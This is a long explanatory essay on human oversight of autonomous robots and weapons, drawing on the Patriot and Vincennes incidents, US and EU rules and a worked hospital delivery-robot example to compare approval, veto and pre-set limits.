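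In this case the crew misread correct data from the ship's system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US military recovered the data, which showed the airliner climbing steadily, although some of the crew had reported that it was descending and speeding up towards them. The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but an operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

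The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is many times longer than the supervisor in the 29-second example would get, but the captain was also directing the fight with the gunboats. When he fired, the aircraft was about ten nautical miles away, roughly 95 seconds from the ship. Waiting another minute might have saved the airliner, but only if somebody had used the time to read the altitude again instead of repeating the earlier reports.

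The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. The large screens in the Vincennes's command centre didn't show altitude, so its captain depended on what others told him. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, recommended changing the displays.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main error | Software classified a jet as a missile | Software classified a jet as a missile | Crew misread correct data |
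| Effect of more time | Probably a new classification | Perhaps a new classification | Little, unless someone rechecked the altitude |
| Most useful information | Working IFF and other units' radar data | Other units' radar data | Altitude trend on the main screen and the other ship's judgement |
| Useful limit set in advance | Narrower criteria for this type of missile | No automatic fire when launchers become ready | Stricter checks near a civil air route |

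An automatic mode with sensible firing conditions would probably not have fired on Flight 655, since the ship's computer had the right speed and altitude, but automatic mode also contributed to White's death. Supervisors are most useful when they have evidence that the software lacks, and neither the Patriot crews nor the captain of the Vincennes had enough such evidence.

### The argument from responsibility

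Philosophers and lawyers also object to autonomous weapons over who is responsible for their mistakes. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by such a weapon. In his view, the programmer couldn't have foreseen the particular choice, the commander didn't control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using the weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

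Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) note in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* that international criminal law requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness for a conviction. If a weapon attacks the wrong people and each person involved had only a small part in the decision, prosecutors may be unable to prove any of these, even though the same act by a soldier would have been a crime. They also make a separate argument from human dignity, that a decision to kill belongs to someone who can recognise the victim as a fellow human being, however accurate the machine is.

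The responsibility argument is weaker against missile defence than against a weapon that roams a large area for hours. An officer who turns on automatic fire beside a busy air route knows roughly what may enter the battery's range, and a court could find that decision reckless. Having a human decide to fire also does not ensure that anyone is held responsible, as when the US military took no disciplinary action against anyone on the Vincennes.

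Requiring approval can also mean that an operator who had 4.8 seconds and one screen to make a decision is blamed for classification criteria that somebody else wrote, a problem known as the "moral crumple zone".

### Meaningful human control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the British campaign group Article 36. The phrase entered UN discussions the following year. It still has no agreed definition, and the United States has objected that it is vague and subjective.

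Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control more precisely in 2018. They argued that a system has to respond to the reasons that matter morally to the people responsible for it, and that its actions have to be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility. Neither condition requires a person to press a button at the moment of firing. Patriot failed the first condition when its criteria did not distinguish a returning jet from a missile. Engineers could have written narrower criteria months earlier, which would have improved control more than a faster operator would have.

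Amoroso and Tamburrini put more weight on the moment of decision. They adapt a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top two levels, a person chooses the target, either alone or from the software's suggestions. At the lower three, the software chooses, and a person must approve the target, can only veto it, or has no involvement after activation. Their default is the top two levels, so even approving a single proposed target would need an internationally agreed exception. This is strict, but choosing between targets requires an operator to compare them, while approving can become a habit. They accept less human control for defences against incoming missiles and shells. In other cases, they would set the level of control according to what the weapon attacks, where and for how long it operates, and how well it perceives its surroundings.

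The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also treats weapons differently according to their targets. The ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council in November that no weapon should put hostilities beyond human control. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position included limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with a requirement for human supervision. Patriot could remain in service under such rules, with tighter limits on when it may fire by itself.

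### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it was last revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording leaves room for automatic fire. Horowitz (2025), who helped oversee the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides.

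The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A working group introduced in 2023 supports them, but the officials still make the decision, Breaking Defense reported. Defensive systems such as Phalanx can be exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or very large attacks. The 2023 version of the directive extended the exemption to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.

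Excluding people as targets is sensible, but it wouldn't have saved the airmen. A jet presumably counts as materiel even with two people inside, and the software had classified this one as a missile.

The 2023 directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. On 16 September, Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version, so the update was probably late or unpublished. Congress may also require humans to keep authority over lethal force, through a provision in the annual defence bill described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

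Military planners seem to be moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while a human monitors, so the human could veto an action but would no longer have to approve it. It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

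If people exercise control mainly through design and review, the reviews have to be thorough. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published answers from officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. This is weak evidence about the directive's reviews, because the projects included surveillance and decision aids as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. But it suggests that the Pentagon can adopt a principle without ensuring that its engineers follow it.

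Reviewers are also under pressure to finish sooner. A Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, instructs officials to treat approval delays as an operational risk and generally to complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A reviewer with ten days can still examine a classification rule far more carefully than an operator with ten seconds. It is reasonable to reuse tests of an unchanged system, but the reviewer's advantage shrinks if the deadline leaves no time for realistic tests.

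### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so one objection can block them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites the Guardian's account that Russia obstructed stricter limits.

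As a compromise, the conference agreed that a group of government experts will spend two years drafting an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and noted that in October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had called for negotiations. The experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

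States that oppose a new treaty generally argue that the existing law of war already applies and that each country can review its own weapons. National review has the advantage that reviewers may have access to secret test data. But other countries can't check the result, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to be lenient. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who examined a Patriot battery couldn't tell which mode its crew would use in a war.

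### Why attacks on people are different

Missile defence is the strongest case for letting a weapon fire without human approval, because the attacker determines how long the defender has to respond. The incoming object is also usually fast, has a recognisable flight path and carries nobody. These conditions seldom hold when the targets are people. Someone running at five metres a second takes 40 seconds to cross 200 metres, and a force attacking people can often choose when to start.

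More time wouldn't make the machine's task easy either. A radar can measure a missile's speed, but no sensor can directly detect whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a fighter about to surrender. The law also requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and that judgement depends on the wider situation.

Supporters of more autonomy reply that a drone that needs approval to strike is useless if enemy jamming cuts it off from its operator, and that an important target such as a mobile rocket launcher may fire and leave within minutes. Holding back can also lead to more deaths if the launcher fires again.

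The need to strike a launcher before it moves is a weak argument for removing human approval while the link works. If the launcher stays in place for five minutes, a ten-second approval uses about 3% of that time. Most of the delay probably comes from finding the target and passing information between headquarters. Software can speed up both while a person still decides. But at the congressional hearing that Army Times covered, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn warned that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control. Someone who receives dozens of machine-made recommendations an hour may lack the time or information to challenge them.

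Jamming is harder to answer. One compromise is to have a person choose a target before the drone loses its link, and to have the drone attack only that target or abort. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact. The compromise works well against a parked launcher. But a drone that loses its link two kilometres from its target, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, takes 72 seconds to arrive, and a truck at half that speed travels a kilometre in that time. The drone then has to follow the truck without confusing it with another, and its operator can't call off the attack if civilians climb aboard.

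An enemy who can jam the link may also try to deceive the sensors. FAS notes that the 2012 directive listed jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failures that can lead a weapon to hit an unintended target. So the drone may be most likely to choose the wrong target when nobody can correct it. Ukraine, whose forces face heavy jamming, was nevertheless among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua.

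## Choosing the form of oversight for a task

How people should oversee a robot depends on the same few facts, whether it is a drone that has lost its link or a parcel robot that has trouble with a padded envelope. The table gives these facts, with rough times, for one or two disputed tasks from each case.

| Task | Time budget | Likely response time | What a person may know that the robot doesn't | Can people undo an error? | Safe fallback | Many needing help at once? | Form that suits |
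|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm near a walker | Under half a second | 1.5 s | Very little | No | Stop | No | Automatic stop; approval of restarts |
| Tractor near field workers | A few seconds | 1.5 s on board, 5 s or more remotely | That a half-hidden shape is a person | No | Stop | Seldom | Field cleared beforehand, or an attentive person on board |
| Picking a parcel | Minutes | 6 s | Where one odd parcel ends and the next begins | Usually | Stand still | Before holidays | Help on request |
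| Household chore | Minutes or hours | Seconds to minutes | What the owner wants | Often | Stand still, if it can balance | Perhaps | Help on request, from the owner first |
| Cutting a duct | Minutes | 10 s | The patient's anatomy and history | No | Hold still | No | Approval |
| Following a breathing tumour | A tenth of a second | 1.5 s | Little once treatment starts | No | Beam off | No | Approval of the plan, then a veto |
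| Partly automated car | 1 to 10 s | 2 to 5 s, or longer | A hazard the car has missed | No | Often none in time | No | Veto, with driver monitoring and automatic braking |
| Robotaxi at a dark signal | Minutes, unless it blocks an ambulance | Seconds, or minutes in a queue | What an unusual scene means | Not a crash | Only off the road | Yes | Help on request, with a rule for when nobody answers |
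| Robot in a damaged building | Seconds to hours | Seconds, or never if the link fails | Which risks are worth taking | Often not | Return to radio range | Perhaps | Shared control, with a rule for lost links |
| Mars rover's drive | Ten minutes | At least 6 minutes, usually a day | The scientists' aims | Not if it gets stuck | Stand still | No | Approval of the day's plan |
| Jet diving at the ground | 1.5 s | Seconds, or never | Whether the dive is deliberate | No | None | No | Automatic recovery, with a veto |
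| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Other units' data and civil air routes | No | None | Yes | Automatic fire only within narrow limits; otherwise approval |

### Where the cases agree and conflict

When the response time exceeds the time budget, people keep control by deciding in advance what the robot may do. Factory engineers set a separation distance and rover planners mark keep-out zones, because even more attentive supervisors would respond too late.

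A supervisor also has to have information the robot lacks. A crew chief can tell where a half-hidden envelope ends, but the Patriot crews mostly saw only their software's output.

Whether a robot can safely stop when it is unsure depends on the kind of robot and where it is. A warehouse arm can stop at any time, but a robotaxi that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance, and a jet can't stop in flight. A robotaxi should therefore, if possible, ask for human help before it enters a junction.

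Auto GCAS and Uber's test software both delayed acting, but Auto GCAS waits only as long as its escape would still succeed. It holds back until the last 1.5 seconds to avoid interrupting alert pilots. Uber's software waited a second for much the same reason, and in the Tempe crash that second was most of the time left for braking.

Frequent calls for help cause few problems in a warehouse, but during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars waiting for help blocked streets. When the human agents are busy, taking some robots out of service is safer than letting robots act with less confidence, because surges in requests tend to come in the conditions where robots make more mistakes. It is also safer to give all the robots the missing fact, as Waymo did when it let staff mark an area as having no power.

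### An ordered assessment

The comparison suggests a sequence of steps for choosing a form of oversight. Several draw on Luckcuck and colleagues' *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for places such as radioactive sites.

1. Split the job into tasks. A new task begins wherever an entry in the table would change, for instance where an error stops being reversible. For each task, Luckcuck and colleagues want designers to write down what must be true before it starts, what should be true afterwards, how it could fail, and what the robot does then.
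2. Ask whether the task needs autonomy. A conveyor or a person may do it as well. The white paper would automate the tasks that harm workers first, even at extra cost, and would consult those workers about which tasks to hand over. It describes a gradual route from remote control, in which the operator gives up a few decisions at a time.
3. Measure the robot alone, the supervisor alone and the two together. Suppose a robot brings the wrong medicine once in 2,000 deliveries, and a nurse who checks packets from a trolley misses one wrong packet in ten. Together they should let through one error in 20,000 deliveries. If the nurse trusts the robot more than the trolley and misses half, the figure is one in 4,000, and only a joint test would reveal it.
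4. Compare the response time with the time budget, and choose a form of oversight from the table below. If none fits, the designers can slow the robot down or give it a better fallback. If that fails too, they shouldn't use the robot for the task.
5. Test for surges and lost links. Testers should make many robots call at once, and should cut the link at the worst moment of each task. The white paper wants autonomous robots to keep remote control as a backup, which makes the link part of the system, so engineers have to show that the link is safe as well.

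| Form | Suits a task when | Weakness to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The robot can wait, and an error would be serious and permanent | People approve out of habit |
| Veto | Waiting would do harm, but somebody watching has time to step in | Attention fades |
| Help on request | The robot can wait, and its confidence predicts its errors | Confident mistakes |
| Limits set in advance, with review afterwards | Errors do little harm, or nobody could respond in time | The limits may be wrong, and the first error gets through |

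Much of the testing can happen in simulation. The white paper cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 software bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. But the joint test in step 3 needs people, because a simulated nurse can't replace a real one.

### A hospital delivery robot

In this invented example, a hospital is considering 20 robots to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. It should first check whether a pneumatic tube, which many hospitals already have, could carry them instead. Robots could carry any items too bulky or fragile for a tube, and each trip would include at least three tasks that need different forms of oversight.

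A hospital robot that needs to use a lift can wait in a marked bay outside without blocking anyone, but if it stops in the doorway it could trap a patient's bed. It should therefore resolve any doubts before it enters. If it can't tell whether there is room, or whether the people waiting need the lift more urgently, it should stay in the bay and ask for help. The lift's metal walls may block its radio signal, so once inside, it must be able to get out at the next safe opportunity and find a bay without a reply from its supervisor.

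If each of the 20 robots takes six rides an hour and calls the supervisor on one ride in 20, a single supervisor gets six calls an hour, or three minutes of work at 30 seconds a call. But when a fire alarm puts the lifts out of service, all 20 robots may call at once, and the last one waits nine and a half minutes. The wait does no harm if 18 of them are in bays and the supervisor deals with the two in doorways first, so the software should rank calls by what each robot is blocking.

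In the corridor, the main danger is that somebody will step out of a doorway. A robot that moves at one metre a second and brakes at one metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop once it starts braking. A sensor that reacts in a tenth of a second adds 0.1 metres, while a remote supervisor who reacts in 1.5 seconds adds 1.5 metres. If a patient appears one metre ahead, only the sensor stops the robot in time.

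The hospital should therefore rely on automatic stopping, set a speed limit in advance, and review near misses every week. A person need only help when something blocks the robot's way. Luckcuck and colleagues would let people near a robot only after someone has demonstrated that it can't harm them under any circumstances, even when it fails. No corridor robot can literally meet that standard, since a patient could trip over one that is standing still. Low speed, low weight and soft edges are a reasonable approximation.

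A nurse should approve each medicine a robot hands to a patient, because the handover can wait a minute and nobody can take back a drug the patient has swallowed. Suppose the robot offers the wrong packet once in 2,000 times, each error that gets past the handover costs $5,000 on average, and the nurse catches 90% of the errors. Approval then prevents an average of $2.25 in losses per handover, while fifteen seconds of the nurse's time costs about 15 cents and needless refusals cost another 3 cents.

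Requiring approval breaks even when the robot makes one error in 25,000 handovers. Showing that errors are rarer than this would take 75,000 handovers without a fault. If each robot makes 30 handovers a day, the hospital could collect these in about four months, and might then stop requiring approval for ordinary medicines. For a drug whose misuse would cost $500,000 on average, the break-even rate is one error in 2.5 million handovers. Showing that errors are rarer than that would take 34 years, so the hospital should keep requiring approval for that drug.

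A nurse who only had to press a button marked "accept" would soon do it out of habit. It is better for the nurse to scan the packet and have the software compare it with the current prescription. The nurse can then concentrate on what may be missing from the record, such as a change the doctor made a minute ago. If the hospital network fails, the robot's drawer should stay locked until somebody opens it with a key and checks the packet by hand. That delay could be dangerous with an emergency drug, so the robots shouldn't carry those.

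### Before, during and after operation

The hospital oversees the robots at three stages. It sets a speed before they start, answers their calls while they run and reviews near misses later. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper mainly about software agents, describes a similar spiral of specification, runtime and inspection.

Oversight before operation catches errors that people can foresee or reproduce in a test, such as a robot that is too fast for a narrow corridor. This is the only stage with enough time for careful argument. But an error missed here affects every robot with the same settings, as happened with Patriot's broad classification criteria. There is also little evidence about how well people do this work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, note that nobody has yet studied anticipatory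 oversight empirically.

People supervising a robot while it works can catch problems nobody foresaw, if they notice them in time. Simple programs can do much of the monitoring. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend that a component whose behaviour is hard to predict, such as a learned classifier, should not control the motors directly. A simpler program should check its output first, preferably on separate hardware so that one fault doesn't disable both. Such a monitor can enforce a speed limit all night, when a person's attention might lapse, but it can enforce only rules that somebody has written.

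Reviewing decisions afterwards can reveal patterns that are invisible in a single decision. A week of failed grasps points to a worn suction cup, for example, though a single failure could be bad luck. Reviewers can also find supervisors' errors, such as answering too quickly. But a review comes too late to protect the first person harmed, and it depends on a complete and accurate record. The crew that survived the MCAS fault the night before the Lion Air crash left the most useful facts out of its report.

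### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Much of the law on human oversight focuses on the period when a system is running. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

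Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The maker can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state.

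Apart from a rule on biometric identification, this wording doesn't require a person to approve each action. A hospital could apparently justify a different form of oversight for each of a robot's tasks. The article also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so a maker that adds a supervisor must still build an accurate system.

The stop requirement is harder to meet when stopping can itself cause harm. A radiotherapy machine is safe once its beam is off, but a surgical robot that freezes while pulling on tissue may injure the patient. The robot's maker has to work out a safe state for each stage of the operation.

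*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that oversight planned in advance is compatible with Article 14, but finds it less clear who should be responsible for it. Article 14 puts duties on the maker, while planning the oversight of a particular use could fall to the deployer under Article 26. This division makes sense for a hospital robot, because the maker knows how fast the robot brakes and the hospital knows which corridor leads to the operating theatres.

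Few of the robots in the comparison come directly under Article 14.

| Robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical or radiotherapy robot | Yes, if its AI counts as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory, warehouse or hospital delivery robot | No, but similar requirements will come through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Car, farm tractor or aircraft | No, because vehicle and aviation laws apply instead | None in Article 14 |
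| Patrol robot that identifies people's faces | Yes, where such use is legal | 2 December 2027 |
| Purely military robot | No | None |

The dates come from the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the December 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and the August 2028 date to AI in products under certain safety laws. The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

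Even the surgical robot's place in the table could change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission can limit the AI Act's application to medical devices where the rules for those devices contain similar requirements. That is reasonable if the requirements are equivalent, but a general duty to manage risk wouldn't replace a specific duty to make the surgeon's override work.

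Machinery law will impose requirements that include human oversight, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment. EUROGIP adds that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Much the same duties may therefore apply to the hospital's delivery robot under another law, if its AI counts as high-risk.

The biometric rule is the strictest part of the article. Two competent people must separately verify an identification before a deployer acts on it, unless the law makes an exception for police or border work. Approval by two people protects better than approval by one person only if the second hasn't seen the first one's answer.

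### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) criticizes the idea behind rules like Article 14. Green examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions. He argued that people can't do what most of these policies expect, because they tend to defer to the software when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm, point to the official who signs off each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

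He proposed moving the scrutiny from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

Uber's test programme closely fits Green's description, although he wasn't writing about robots. The operator's presence made it seem acceptable to put immature software on public roads, even though her employer did little to check that she was watching. Article 14 is open to the same criticism where it relies on people being aware of automation bias. In Volvo's experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it.

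One reply is that Green's criticism applies mainly to people who must approve every decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a person whose action is a necessary step in each decision and one who stands outside the process and can intervene. They count only the second as human oversight, and argue that a person who is really able to intervene may protect people better than one who routinely approves every decision.

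Whether the supervisor is a necessary step in the process or stands outside it matters less than whether they form their own judgement in time to act on it. The driver of a partly automated car stands outside the process and may be watching a television programme. A surgeon who has to mark the duct before the robot cuts it is a necessary step and provides a real check.

Other researchers reply that oversight fails for reasons that designers can identify and often remove. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others proposed in 2024. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which tiredness can weaken), and the intention to do the job properly. Each condition can fail on its own. The officer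 watching Patriot's screen could hold fire but knew too little to recognise the problem. Uber's operator had a working brake but wasn't watching the road.

The same researchers watched people struggle with a badly designed oversight task. They told psychologists and computer scientists that university rules required a human check of an AI system's marks, then gave them 20 minutes to check the marks for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. A warehouse that sends its crew chiefs only the doubtful picks already divides the work this way.

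The 2026 study by Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work tedious and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. After two months the researchers added features to the review software that let tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with colleagues and get feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant once based on the tutors' comments.

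The tutors liked being able to choose and share, and in questionnaires all but one felt more competent at the task than before. They still doubted that their work made a difference. They also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set that standard and that no interface can supply it. The same is true of robots. If a remote agent isn't sure whether to let a car pass a stationary school bus, a clear rule will help more than a better screen.

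Both studies were small, and their participants read text rather than supervised robots. The field study measured how the tutors felt about the work, but not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. It is evidence that oversight can be a better job, which probably helps people stay attentive, but not yet evidence that this kind of oversight prevents more harm.

Regulators could ask for the missing measurement of whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist would confirm that a robot has a stop button, while an experiment would show how often people press it when they should.

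Such an experiment needn't be very expensive for approval and help on request. The hospital could load 100 wrong packets under controlled conditions and count how many the nurses refuse. If they refuse 90, the hospital can be 95% confident that they catch at least 83% of such errors, as long as they behave as usual during the test. Planting errors would also make them less rare, which helps people notice them. Tests of drivers need tracks and simulators, because researchers can't put pedestrians in front of cars on public roads.

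Green's claim that people can't supervise effectively is too general for robots. Crew chiefs get stuck parcel robots moving again all day, and Uber's operators must have corrected their immature self-driving cars many times. His second claim is stronger. A company that hasn't measured how well its supervisors perform should not present them as a safeguard.

### Who should have to prove what

Assessing each task separately is risky because an operator who wants to save wages can use the assessment to justify removing supervision. The operator chooses how to divide the job into tasks, what cost to assign to an injury, and which months of data to count. Each task can then look safe enough even when the whole job does not. For example, if a job consists of 50 tasks and the robot gets each one wrong once in 10,000 times, it makes a mistake in about one job in 200.

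An operator should also have to meet a limit for the whole job. Someone who doesn't gain from the savings should approve how the job is divided into tasks and what value is placed on harm. Farmworkers, nurses and firefighters could help with this, since they know how people behave around the robots and would suffer from a mistake.

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove a supervisor who could act in time. That is usually the operator, who has the records and keeps the savings, while patients or pedestrians bear much of the risk. More evidence should be required when more could be lost. A few hundred faultless decisions may be enough for a robot that handles parcels but far too few for one that makes surgical cuts. An operator who claims that a supervisor makes a doubtful robot safe should also have to show that the supervisor catches its errors.

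This burden of proof shouldn't keep human supervision in place where it can't work. Air forces relied for years on pilots to respond to warnings while a system that could have saved some of them lacked funding. Where people are too slow, the robot should have to do better than the best practical alternative, and demanding proof that it is nearly perfect could lead to deaths. Regulators can limit the risk by first allowing a few robots in a small area for a fixed period.

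To let others check their case, operators should disclose at least the following for each task:

- how many decisions the robot made, how many were wrong, and how many near misses there were
- how often supervisors intervened, and how often they were right to do so
- the slowest response times as well as the average, including calls that nobody answered
- the number of robots per supervisor, and the results of tests with surges and lost links
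- every change to the software, staffing or operating limits since the last assessment

Companies may object that competitors would learn from these figures. A regulator could receive the full records and publish only rates and waiting times, which reveal little about how the software works. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked about remote assistance withheld even the frequency of calls, so voluntary disclosure probably won't be enough.

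Permission to reduce supervision should also lapse when the evidence for it no longer applies. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend checking any change to a robot's hardware or software against its original design and safety evidence. The same check should follow a serious error or a move to a new place. If the hospital fits its robots with new drawers, nurses should go back to approving every handover until new evidence justifies the exemption again.
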